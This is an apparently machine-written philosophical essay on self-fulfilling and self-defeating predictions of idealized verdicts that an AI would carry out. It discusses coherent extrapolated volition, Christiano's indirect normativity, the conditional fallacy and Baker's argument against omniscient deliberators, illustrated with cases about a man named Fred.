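# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions of idealized verdicts that an AI will carry out

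## Predicting a verdict that will then be carried out

An extrapolated verdict is what a person or group would want or choose under specified better conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence would have the AI predict these verdicts and carry them out, rather than simply obey people's orders. The idealized self is the hypothetical improved person whose verdict the AI predicts, and enactment means carrying out that verdict.

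Predicting an eclipse does not affect the moon, but an AI that predicts what people would want, and then changes their lives to match, may change what they would want. The idealized self may answer differently once it knows that an AI will act on the answer, and real people may change their minds once they hear the prediction. The prediction can therefore make itself true or false. Economists and sociologists knew of both effects from price forecasts and rumours about banks long before anyone considered them a problem for AI.

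### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His first example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses A and asks for that box, but a helper knows that the diamond is in B.

Fred asked for box A, but Yudkowsky does not think that giving it to him helps him. He explains the problem in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens A. He will predictably wish he had chosen B, whereas he would not have regretted choosing B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "A" was only his guess at which box that was. And if he had known one simple fact, where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition, as distinct from his decision. The first two tests depend on how Fred feels after the helper has acted,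 and the last two on what he would have asked for beforehand if he had been better informed. In this example, all four favor box B.

In this example, Fred lacks only one fact that his idealized self knows. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and an opinion on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become. To predict his verdict, the AI has to estimate what Fred would want if he gained new knowledge, sat and thought for a year, or had fifty more years to grow up.

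Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would weigh the strength of those wishes as well as the number of people who share them. A strong, consistent preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, self-contradictory one in 60%. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which would first be used to find out what procedure people would prefer instead. Arbital's later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps the core of the proposal and warns against trying it with the first advanced AI.

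Recent writers mostly treat the proposal as a precursor. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, drops the assumption that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) still moves from what people's choices reveal to an idealized target, but sets minimum requirements for honesty, accuracy, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. Neither change removes the difficulty about enactment if an AI still predicts an idealized verdict and acts on it.

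### The banana and the order of evaluation

Yudkowsky described this difficulty in 2004, using the example of a person who would not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly that he wanted one if he did not. He calls this muddle and distinguishes it from spread, which is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Better information about the person can often reduce spread, but it does not reduce muddle, because the person in the example is perfectly predictable either way. An AI could know exactly what would follow from giving him the banana or withholding it and still be unable to say whether he wants it, because the answer depends on what the AI does. The test of regret, which worked well for the boxes, rules out both options here because he would object to either one.

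Under the 2004 proposal, muddled preferences carry less weight, and muddle weakens the case for acting more than it weakens the case for holding back. When muddle and spread together grow too large, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This caution is sensible, but it does not fully resolve the example, because it is the person denied the banana who complains.

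A second passage, which comes closer to the general problem, has the AI look ahead and check whether what people do now threatens things they will later value. But the AI's own output will be one of the main forces shaping that future. It needs a forecast to decide what to do, and the forecast depends on what it decides. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem", meaning which calculation comes first, to avoid an infinite recursion. Arbital raises a similar objection to a simpler scheme, in which the AI only predicts what civilizations would think a thousand years from now, because the AI itself affects what they will think.

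Yudkowsky hints at a solution in his reply to a reader who asked whether a few wise people might have better goals than everyone else. People can't define wisdom by asking what they would mean by it if they were already wiser. But they can ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask again as someone wiser by that definition, and so on. In his words, the order of evaluation "cannot be recursive", but it can "iterate into a steady state", where asking again gives the same answer.

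Yudkowsky gives no argument that the repetition ever reaches a stable answer. In the banana example it never does, because the person doesn't want the banana if the answer is "give it to him", but does want it if the answer is corrected to "keep it back", so the corrections alternate forever. Yudkowsky also allows that different starting definitions of volition might settle at different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and is content with that as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

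### Predictions that people hear about

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones. The people whose behaviour is predicted never learn of a private prediction, but a public prediction is announced and can therefore change what it predicts.

A bank run is the standard case of a public prediction that makes itself true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a rumour in 1932 that the Last National Bank, which was solvent, was insolvent. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes how one depositor believes the rumour and withdraws his money, which makes a second depositor more inclined to believe it. She withdraws hers, and the two withdrawals together persuade a third. Eventually the withdrawals cause the bank to fail.

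Traffic forecasts, by contrast, can defeat themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that if a navigation service predicts a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to who responds. Depositors in a bank run are what he calls trackers, who do what they expect others to do, while drivers choosing a road are hermits, who do the opposite. The same prediction can therefore make an outcome more likely when announced to trackers and less likely when announced to hermits.

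In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued, in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would invalidate itself by causing activity that altered the outcome it described. He compared this to Sherlock Holmes's flight by train from Professor Moriarty, in which each man keeps revising his choice of station according to what he thinks the other will guess. Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", held that the effect occurs only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year as them, replied to arguments like Morgenstern's that under certain conditions some public prediction will come true even after people have reacted to it.

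### Two loops

An extrapolated verdict can feed back on itself in two ways. Suppose Fred owns a farm and asks an AI to keep or sell it, whichever he would choose if he knew everything relevant about prices, his health and his children's plans, and had a year to think it over.

The enactment loop runs inside the extrapolation, because the idealized Fred learns after his year of thinking that the AI will carry out his answer. If he says "sell", the AI will sell the farm by morning, and the actual Fred, who has not had that year, will wake up without it. The idealized Fred may therefore believe that selling is best and still answer "keep it for now". He may also exaggerate his preference if he suspects that the AI discounts weak ones. All of this can happen even if the actual Fred hears nothing.

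Arbital describes a design in which the loop would arise, so the designer adds a rule to break it. The AI first extrapolates what everyone on Earth would want, then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to accept or reject the result. If any hypothetical person in the first step worries about this later check, the AI continues as though that person had never had the worry. Otherwise, the existence of the check would influence the extrapolation, and through it the actual future.

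In the announcement loop, the prediction can change the verdict by changing the real person. If the AI tells the actual Fred that on reflection he would sell the farm, he might begin to see it as a burden, or he might spend the week mending fences to prove the AI wrong. Either way, he is no longer quite the man the AI extrapolated from. Yudkowsky insists that an extrapolation must start from "the foothills of your current self", so if Fred's current self changes, the extrapolation has a new starting point and may reach a different verdict.

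Fixing one loop can leave the other in place. Keeping the verdict secret from Fred breaks the announcement loop, but the idealized Fred still knows that the AI will act on his answer. Hiding this from the idealized Fred doesn't change how the real Fred reacts when he hears the verdict.

Keeping the verdict secret is also harder than it looks. Once the AI has sold the farm, Fred can infer the verdict from the sale, and he will know it when he asks the AI his next question. An AI that enacts verdicts over many years, in front of the people concerned, reveals its predictions even if it never announces them. An AI that helps without displaying its reasoning, as Yudkowsky prefers, would reveal them more slowly but would still reveal them.

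### What would make an announcement correct

Waiting to see what happens, the usual way to check a forecast, is useless when an AI does whatever it announces, because the AI cannot be wrong about the event. If it announces "Fred's farm will be sold" and then sells the farm, its prediction is true. The opposite prediction would have been just as true if the AI had announced it and kept the farm. The AI could also predict that Fred will get the empty box, hand it to him, and be right.

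The AI's prediction can be wrong about Fred, because it has to be tested against what he would choose under the specified conditions. *Position* makes the general point that the criterion of correctness for coherent extrapolated volition is still what humanity would want. The AI's power to carry out an announcement doesn't change that criterion.

An announced verdict must be compared with the verdict that exists after people have heard the announcement, because the announcement may change the verdict. If P is the announced verdict and R(P) is the extrapolated verdict that results when the AI announces P, the announcement is correct when R(P) = P. R is called the response function, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use for forecasts in general, with the outcome in place of the verdict. R depends on what the idealized self is stipulated to know about enactment, so that stipulation must stay fixed.

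Suppose a town asks an AI what percentage of a fund its residents would, on reflection, spend on flood defences. If the AI keeps its prediction private, the extrapolated verdict is 60. The AI announces 60. Some residents, reassured that the defences are coming, start to care more about the school roof, and the verdict drops to 48. The announcement was incorrect, even though it matched the private prediction and the AI is able to spend 60%. If every extra point in the announcement lowers the verdict by half a point, then the verdict after an announcement of P is R(P) = 78 − P/2. The correct announcement is 52, because R(52) = 52.

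The residents who will live with the decision have heard the announcement, and on reflection they would no longer want 60. There is still some merit in the objection that 60 was their honest verdict and that the announcement contaminated 52. The condition R(P) = P guarantees only that the announcement and the verdict agree, not that 52 is the wiser figure.

Announcing a prediction can also make it correct. Merton complained that a self-fulfilling prophecy "perpetuates a reign of error", because the prophet cites the course of events as proof that he was right from the start. Suppose Fred believes whatever the AI tells him about his deeper wishes, and the belief survives his imagined year of reflection. Then the verdict will match whichever one the AI announces, "sell" or "keep". Either announcement would be correct, but neither would be evidence of what Fred wanted before the AI spoke.

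Biggs distinguishes the cases by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. A teacher's good opinion of an able pupil created the pupil's good results if a low opinion would have made them worse, but only reflected the facts if the results would have been the same anyway. Applying this test to Fred requires knowing what his verdict would have been after a different announcement, and a single announcement to him can't show that. Biggs adds that in a true self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of those involved get the direction of causation wrong and think they have discovered something that their own belief produced. A man who hears from a very capable machine what he would want on reflection could easily make that mistake.

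## Choosing what the idealized self is told about its role

Before an AI can predict an extrapolated verdict, its designers must decide how the idealized self believes its answer will be used. They can ask for an opinion nobody will act on, advice the actual person can ignore, or a decision the AI will carry out. Each looks like a way to find out what someone would want on reflection, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

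Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, so the verdict is an opinion. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, the verdict is a decision, because a machine computes the right answer to "What should the machine do?" and then does it. Moral philosophers have worked out in some detail a version in which the idealized self gives advice, for reasons unrelated to AI.

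### Fred's mother

Suppose Fred's mother is eighty-six and lives alone in a rented house. She has fallen twice since the spring. She wants to stay, and years ago Fred promised her that she could. A good care home has a free room, but taking it would mean giving up her house with no way to get it back. Fred, who has slept badly for a month, asks an AI to do whatever he would choose if he knew her medical prospects and what daily life in the care home is like, and had a year to think about it.

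If the AI's designers want an opinion, they have the idealized Fred consider whether his mother would be better off in the home. He thinks about her falls, her long evenings alone and the staff who are awake at night, and concludes that she probably would.

If they want advice, the idealized Fred has to consider what the actual Fred should do. The actual Fred is tired, has a promise on his conscience, and would handle a sudden move badly. His mother would feel ambushed, and he might bring her back within a fortnight to a house that is no longer hers. So although the idealized Fred still thinks she would be better off in the home, he advises the actual Fred to hire a night carer for three months and take her to the home for lunch now and then, until the place is familiar and they can talk about it.

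When the idealized Fred is asked for a decision, he learns that the AI will act on his answer tomorrow morning. It can sign the papers, pay the deposit and send a car. It can also hire the carer, but it can't have the conversation Fred owes his mother, which the gradual plan depended on. Given a choice between moving her tomorrow and not moving her, he answers that she should stay.

The idealized Fred has the same medical facts and the same beliefs about them in all three cases. An AI that predicted his opinion perfectly and then acted on it would move his mother, contrary to what he would have decided if the choice were his.

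### Why the answer shifts

Greater stakes account for some of the difference. Say the idealized Fred is 70% confident that the home is better for her. If he is right, moving her gains her 10 points of welfare. If he is wrong, she has lost her house and declines among strangers, a loss of 30 points. Leaving her where she is counts as zero. The expected value of moving her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so he should refuse unless his confidence exceeds 75%. He can therefore consistently believe that she would probably be better off in the home and refuse to move her. Greater stakes also give him a reason to think harder, perhaps by spending another month on the inspection reports, and his 70% may change as a result. Designers could reduce the difference by asking for his opinion on whether moving her is worth the risk instead of on where she would probably be better off.

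Better wording does less about felt responsibility. If an AI will move a man's mother into a care home on his word, he breaks a promise by telling it to, though merely giving an opinion wouldn't break it. He may refuse for that reason even when the expected value favors the move. He may also feel worse about a harm he ordered than about one he allowed, so a fall at home would trouble him less than the same fall in the care home. Or he may feel less responsible because he can tell himself that the machine did it, and so order something he would never have done himself.

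Concern for how the actual person will live with the result is easier to defend. The actual Fred will visit on Sunday without the year of thought that made the move seem right, and he will have to explain to his mother a decision he doesn't understand himself. The idealized Fred has no reason to consider that burden when he is only giving an opinion.

Finally, he may answer strategically, giving whatever answer gets him the outcome he wants. Suppose Fred and his sister disagree about how many days of paid care their mother needs each week, and the AI will buy the average of their two extrapolated verdicts. On reflection Fred favors four days and his sister two, so honest answers would produce three. But if the idealized Fred expects his sister to say two, he can get his four days by saying six. She can anticipate this and lower her own answer. They end up with Fred saying seven and his sister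 zero, since neither can then do better by changing their answer, and the AI buys three and a half days. That is close to what honest answers would have produced, but the AI has learned only that Fred wants more care for their mother than his sister does.

Strategy is the clearest distortion of these mechanisms, because it can lead the idealized Fred to say something other than what he thinks should happen. Most people would want a wiser version of themselves to pay attention to the stakes and to the actual Fred's Sunday. Responsibility could be a distortion or something people would want. The mechanisms don't always favor caution. If the idealized Fred knows that his actual self will put off the move until a third fall, he might advise only hiring a carer, because that is the most he can hope for, yet be glad to have an AI arrange the move.

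### The conditional fallacy and the adviser

Philosophers met a related problem when they tried to define what a person has reason to do by what an improved version of that person would want. On the simplest definition, Fred has a reason to do something if he would want to do it were he fully informed and rational. In 1978 Robert Shope described a mistake that is easy to make in such definitions, which he called the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to analyse a statement about how things are by saying what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that the condition would change what the statement describes.

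Fred, for example, doesn't know how quickly his mother's illness will progress, so he has a good reason to ask her doctor. Imagining him fully informed removes the ignorance that gives him this reason, and the informed Fred would have no wish to ask. By the simple definition, the actual Fred therefore has no reason to ask either, which is absurd.

Peter Railton repaired the definition in 1986. In his version, the improved self reports what he would want his actual self to want if he were about to be in that self's condition and circumstances, rather than what he wants for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about Lonnie's body, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even if he isn't thirsty himself. Similarly, an informed Fred who has no questions left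 can still want the ignorant Fred to ring the doctor.

Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, argued for a similar view by contrasting an adviser with an example to copy. Overton, reviewing that paper, explains that people who treat the better self as an adviser seek advice for someone in their present psychological state, while those who treat it as an example look to a self who doesn't share that state. The difference matters whenever the better self can do something that the actual person can't do, or can do only at some sacrifice.

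*Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) describes a man who cares only about getting pleasure and avoiding pain. Eating an apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so his fully rational counterpart eats the apple. But the chocolate is in front of him, and he can resist it only by a painful act of self-control. If he should copy his counterpart, he should eat the apple however painful that is. An adviser would take the pain into account and, if it were bad enough, would no longer want him to eat the apple.

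Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the adviser model against critics who doubt that it connects reasons with the person's own motivation. Tubert argues that the model depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can't account for reasons without that connection. This makes the model attractive for an AI that will act for Fred, since the verdict should suit Fred as he is, including his promise and his bad nights.

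### When the advice is binding

In Smith's case, the man has to act on the advice himself, and his rational counterpart takes into account how hard that will be. The counterpart held back from recommending the apple only because self-control is painful for the man. If an AI will carry out the advice by taking the chocolate away, he no longer needs self-control, and the counterpart can recommend the apple. The verdict changes even though the man and his tastes stay the same. But he may resent coming home to find the chocolate gone, so the counterpart now has to weigh that resentment instead of the pain.

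Advisers also adjust their advice for how much of it people will follow. Someone who wants Fred to visit his mother twice a week, and who knows that Fred does about half of what he is told, may sensibly tell him to go four times. An AI carrying out that advice would book all four visits, twice as many as the adviser wants.

Railton's repair still partly helps here, because it keeps the idealized self's attention on the actual person's circumstances. Those circumstances now include an AI waiting to act, so a fully informed idealized self ought to know about it. He can then consider what he would want the AI to do if he were about to become Fred and live with the consequences. This also guards against the idealized self having lost interest in Fred.

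But such an adviser is closer to a guardian, because Fred can no longer hear the advice and decide it is wrong. The repair also doesn't stop the adviser from exaggerating to outvote Fred's sister. The conditional fallacy can also return in a new form. The designers wanted to learn what Fred would want if he knew more and thought longer, but by telling the idealized Fred that his word is final, they have also given him power over his mother's life. If he answers "leave her" mainly to keep his conscience clear, the verdict reflects a worry that came with the role. Calling the role "advice" doesn't prevent this, because he will respond to what he believes the AI will do with his answer.

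### Christiano's hypothetical person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes the decision framing about as far as it can go, because the hypothetical person's output defines the AI's goal. Paul Christiano was trying to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers describe a process for working out what an AI should pursue instead of stating the goal themselves. He thought he had given the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

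The discussion of Christiano's summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, calls the two parts of the construction H and T. H is a mathematical description of a particular human brain, which the definition recovers from brain-imaging data. T is an idealized computer with unlimited power. The person described by H works at T for as long as the problem takes, can simulate colleagues or whole societies, and finally produces a number. The AI's goal, U, is to make that number as high as possible. The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this process, not run it. A person can reason about it in the same way and be fairly sure that the number would be low if the AI tortured people.

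The simulated person can make the number depend on the AI's conduct. Christiano suggests that the person might simulate the original AI and use the number to encourage detailed changes in its behaviour, such as replacing itself with a different sort of agent. The simulated people can even watch the AI reasoning about them when they decide how to reward it. One commenter describes this as a trade between an AI that controls the real world but cares only about the number and simulated people who control the number and care about the real world. On this description, the number is an incentive, and the AI can't read it as a plain report of what someone thinks is good.

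Another commenter objected by comparing the setup to a kidnapping. Someone locked in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, might give the wrong answer out of spite after ten years, and a simulated prisoner would feel the same. Christiano replied that the simulated person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by building a very pleasant place to work and a community to share it. That answers the complaint about boredom and isolation fairly well, but the same commenter thought it created a new problem, since someone who can have any pleasure at will might put off the question indefinitely.

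Christiano's reply also pointed out that anyone who woke up beside an apparently infinitely powerful computer would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected that discovery to change his own views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter morally. His hypothetical self would have far more reason to care about that question than the actual Christiano, who has little. One commenter added that if human values are largely selfish, the simulated people would make the AI value them instead of the biological humans outside. Their answers would then be strategic and would serve people who exist only in the definition.

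All of this follows from the hypothetical person's understanding of their position, even if the AI gains no influence over the person, which would be a further danger. Christiano later acknowledged the concern that such people would be very unlike real ones and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. He ranked it below the concern that an AI might be unable to reason about the abstract definition at all.

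### Carlsmith's ghosts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sometimes consults a much less powerful adviser, an imagined "ghost" version of himself that floats free of his body, travels anywhere in space and time, and replays history with the details changed. The ghost has unlimited patience but isn't much cleverer than he is, works alone, and can't modify itself. Carlsmith trusts it more because it is so ordinary, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something.

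The ghost stands outside society. When Fred talks about his mother's care, he is also showing his sister and the neighbors what kind of son he is, but his ghost has no such audience. Carlsmith's ghost starts out wanting status as much as Carlsmith does, but it has no normal way to get any. It can still take his wish for status and the social pressures he lives under into account when it advises him. Fred's ghost could likewise be untroubled by his sister's anger and still consider how a quarrel with her would hurt him.

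Distance also has a drawback, however. Carlsmith expects the ghost to become less attached to him in particular as it sees how many other people there are. A ghost of Fred that had watched every family on the waiting list might decide to give the room to somebody else's mother. One commenter saw no reason to imagine his own idealized self becoming this detached. Carlsmith answers that the choice of idealization is ultimately up to each person.

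He takes the same view of what the ghosts recommend. In a more ambitious version, he lets the ghost copy itself, talk to others and build a civilization, and he becomes less confident as its members grow harder to understand. He can accept this because he treats them as candidate advisers and does not think that any hypothetical self binds the actual one. Fred could say the same about his own ghost if it only gave him advice, but not if an AI were going to carry out whatever it recommended.

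Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's argument, agreed that an idealized self's judgment doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful guide for people too busy averting disaster to work things out directly. Using it as a guide requires some protection against procedures that cause the resulting self to approve of them. As Carlsmith points out, a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as enlightenment. Christiano suggested taking small steps, with the person at each step endorsing the next. The actual Fred might trust a Fred who has slept for a week, and the rested Fred might trust one who has also read the medical file. Christiano expected the method to lose its value quickly once the first few steps had fixed the most obvious faults in a person's situation. He added that even simple steps can favor some of a person's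 conflicting desires over others.

The same method could settle what the idealized self learns about its role. The actual Fred would choose whether the rested Fred knows that an AI will act on his answer, and the rested Fred would choose for his successor. Fred, rather than a designer he has never met, would then be responsible for the choice, but he might still choose whichever framing he expects to keep his mother at home.

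### What speaks for each framing

Telling the idealized self that it is only giving an opinion produces the least distorted evidence of what it believes, because someone who thinks that nothing depends on the answer has no reason to exaggerate or fear blame. But this only works while the idealized self doesn't suspect the truth, and a version of Fred with a year to think may well wonder why anyone would put so much effort into getting an opinion they won't use. If the AI is going to act on the answer, the designers are also withholding a relevant fact from someone who is supposed to know all of them.

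Asking the idealized self for advice suits an AI that shows Fred the verdict and then waits for his decision. The advice takes account of his exhaustion and his promise, and he is free to refuse it. If the AI acts without waiting, it carries out all of the advice, even if the idealized self expected Fred to follow only half.

When the AI really will act, the decision framing is the only true description of the idealized self's role. It also lets him object to how or when the AI acts, by answering "not tomorrow" or "not before Fred has talked to her". The program in *implementing our considered judgment* consults a person about 1% of the time and predicts what they would have said the rest of the time, so it keeps collecting real answers from someone who knows that those answers have real consequences. Nobody can collect such answers from a Fred who has had an extra year to think. Strategic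 answering also remains a problem wherever the AI combines several people's verdicts.

For an AI that enacts what it predicts, the decision framing is the best of the three, provided that the idealized self answers as someone about to take the actual person's place. The designers should also predict the idealized self's opinion. If the idealized Fred thinks that his mother would be better off in the home but won't let the AI move her there, they should find out why before anyone moves her.

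## Can the idealized self know its verdict before reaching it?

An idealized self that knows everything also knows its own verdict. The idealized Fred already knows whether he will send his mother to the care home before he starts to think about it, so he seems to have nothing left to think about. If he can't deliberate, the AI has no considered verdict to predict.

### Levi's claim about deliberation

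The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the difficulty in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his view, a person who is still choosing between options can't predict which one she will choose. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that she can't be certain which option she will choose, from a strong version, that she can't even assign probabilities to choosing each option.

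Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong version with an argument about betting. Suppose Fred can keep his mother at home or move her, and prefers to keep her at home. Someone offers him a ticket that pays $100 if he keeps her there. He can guarantee the payout, so he should be willing to pay anything up to $100 for the ticket. If the price a person will pay for a bet measures how probable he thinks the outcome is, Fred must be certain that he will keep her at home. By the weak version, moving her is then not one of his options. The same reasoning removes every option except the ones he likes best, so the rules of rational choice have nothing left to exclude. Levi concludes that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. He adds that doing so wouldn't be contradictory, but the probabilities would be useless for deliberation.

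Rabinowicz objects that the ticket spoils the measurement because it gives Fred a new reason to keep his mother at home. Bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities, but people may still have these probabilities. They may even be useful, since someone very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save time by not examining it closely. Levi answers that a bet could measure Fred's probability properly only if the choice were not his to make, in which case he wouldn't be deliberating. That still assumes that a probability must be something a person could bet on, which Rabinowicz denies. Hájek also rejects the strong version in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, although Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he overlooks its most plausible form.

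Rabinowicz has the better of this exchange, but it is about probabilities, and an idealized self that knew everything would be certain.

### Baker's argument

Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, builds on the weak version to argue that a perfectly rational omniscient agent is impossible. He begins with three premises:

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she can't deliberate about whether to do it.
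2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible action.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.

If all three are true, no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Baker then revises the argument to meet two objections. The first is that people often know what they will do because they have already decided. If Fred decides on Tuesday to hire a carer, he knows on Wednesday that he will hire one, and this knowledge came from his deliberation and did not prevent it. Baker therefore restricts the argument to knowledge from other sources, such as brain scans, oracles or psychological laws. An omniscient agent has that kind of knowledge about all her actions, so the conclusion still follows.

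The other objection is that ordinary knowledge leaves room for doubt. A man may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, and still think about his reasons for finishing it, because doing so might strengthen his resolve this time. Baker accepts this too, and replaces knowledge with certainty. An omniscient agent would be certain of everything she knew, because she would know that she was omniscient and that any evidence against her beliefs was misleading.

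A critic could instead deny that a perfect agent needs to be able to deliberate. Pendergraft takes this view of God in *Against deliberation restrictions*, arguing that God doesn't need to weigh options because he already knows which is best. Baker replies that defenders of ideal agents can't easily say the same. On one version of their theory, for example, a desire counts as rational if it would survive well-informed self-criticism, and self-criticism is largely deliberation. Defenders of extrapolated volition have a similar reason to accept that an ideal agent must be able to deliberate, because their theory depends on what people would want if they thought for longer, not only if they had more facts.

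### Would an omniscient agent be a fatalist?

It still isn't obvious why certainty should make deliberation pointless. David Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, agrees that there is no point in deliberating about something unavoidable, but argues that believing "I will do this" is no reason to believe "I can't avoid doing this". Necessarily, if Fred will move his mother, he will move her, but it doesn't follow that if he will move her, he must. Hunt compares the mistake to that of a soldier in a foxhole who reasons that either a bullet will hit him or it won't, so there is no point in keeping his head down. He suspects that this kind of fatalism is why it seems so obvious that people can't deliberate about what they already know they will do.

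Baker grants that Hunt is right about ordinary people, but argues that an omniscient agent really would have to reason like a fatalist. Let p stand for "Fred moves his mother", and let □p mean that p is true in every future that Fred has the power to bring about. Hunt's point is that p doesn't generally imply □p. Baker tries to show that it does if Fred is omniscient and perfectly rational:

- Fred will move his mother, and he is certain of it. He is also certain that he will do it only by deciding to.
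- He didn't become certain by making a decision, and no evidence could count against what he believes. Nothing he chooses to do can therefore change his mind about what will happen.
- A perfectly rational person can't decide to do one thing while remaining certain that he will do another.
- Fred therefore can't decide to keep his mother at home. Since he can't choose that future, it is outside his power, and □p is true.

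An ordinary Fred escapes this conclusion because he can abandon his prediction when he changes his mind.

Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives a reason to doubt that this makes deliberation pointless. She distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that no decision can affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but she has no decision to make about it. Another woman may trust her best friend's prediction that she will adopt a child, and be sure that she will, without having decided yet. She still has to work through her reasons and decide, because she won't adopt unless she decides to. Her confidence in the prediction can grow as she comes to see the reasons her friend expected her to see.

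For Baker's proof, this suggests that an omniscient Fred can't decide against the verdict he foresees but might still decide for it. His mother moves only because he makes that decision. But Hieronymi's woman hasn't yet seen her reasons in the way that will persuade her. Pendergraft's main example has the same feature. Gavin is the last of many plaintiffs to receive a settlement offer. He knows he will accept because all the others have, but he hasn't seen the terms and can still weigh them when he does. Pendergraft thinks Gavin could weigh them even if he were certain he would accept. But an omniscient Gavin would already know the terms and everything that mattered about them.

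Baker's argument is therefore much stronger against an agent who knows everything than against a well-informed Fred who learns his verdict before he has thought the question through. The danger for Fred is that the prediction will conflict with his own reasons, which is where Hieronymi thinks the real trouble with predicting oneself begins. If he hears "you will move her" while the reasons still seem to him to favor keeping her at home, he may stop examining them.

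### What Baker's argument rules out

Baker argues against any theory that explains all practical reasons by what a perfectly rational, omniscient version of a person would do or advise, as Michael Smith's does. He does not settle whether his argument also threatens narrower accounts, which use an idealized agent to explain only what is good for a person, as Railton's does, or only what morality requires, but he suspects that it threatens some of them and not others.

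An extrapolation requires less than any of these theories. It needs a verdict that an AI can predict, but its designers don't have to claim that the verdict gives Fred his reasons. They can ask about a Fred who knows a great deal about care homes and his mother's illness and has had a year to think. Baker's argument doesn't rule out that Fred. The problem returns if they write "if he knew everything" and the AI takes them literally. If Baker is right, they have asked about someone who couldn't exist, and the answer will depend on how the AI revises the question to make it answerable.

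Baker describes three possible repairs. The agent could be ignorant of her own future actions, be unable to control herself by deliberating, or deliberate double-mindedly despite what she knows. These agents might reach different verdicts, and he sees no principled way to decide which is the least imperfect. That is a serious objection to a theory that needs one correct answer about a person's reasons. Designers can accept the lack of a principled choice if they choose a repair openly and check whether the others would change the verdict.

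### Leaving the verdict out

The most natural fix is to withhold the verdict from the idealized self. The AI can still know it because, as Hunt points out, a belief about what someone will do can interfere only with the believer's own deliberation. Withholding the verdict also deals with a contrary Fred, who would do the opposite of whatever the AI told him he would do. But some verdicts may remain unpredictable. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and the situation.

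Designers should be careful not to leave out too much. Stephen White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that Levi's thesis applies only to the choice a person is making now. If someone lying in bed takes the fact that she will probably stay there as a reason to get up, and does get up, she has destroyed the basis for her decision. Predictions about later choices don't undermine themselves, and responsible people use them. In White's example, someone would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but knows she will probably say something cruel once they are talking, so she may do better to send an email.

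Berislav Marušić objects that predicting one's own conduct in this way is evasive, because it treats a choice as something that merely happens. White answers that the daughter is only admitting that she can't settle the matter by making a resolution before the call. She can admit this and still accept that she would be responsible for what she said.

White's limit is that people may not use their expected failings as an excuse to gain something they would otherwise have to give up. Suppose Fred foresees that after a few months he will stop visiting his mother every week. He could reasonably choose a care home near his sister, so that his mother will still have company. He would still be taking seriously her need for company, which is also a reason for him to keep visiting. But if he picks a cheaper home two hours away because he won't be visiting much anyway, he is profiting from his own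 neglect. The idealized Fred therefore needs forecasts of how the actual Fred will behave, and the designers should withhold from him only the verdict he is trying to reach.

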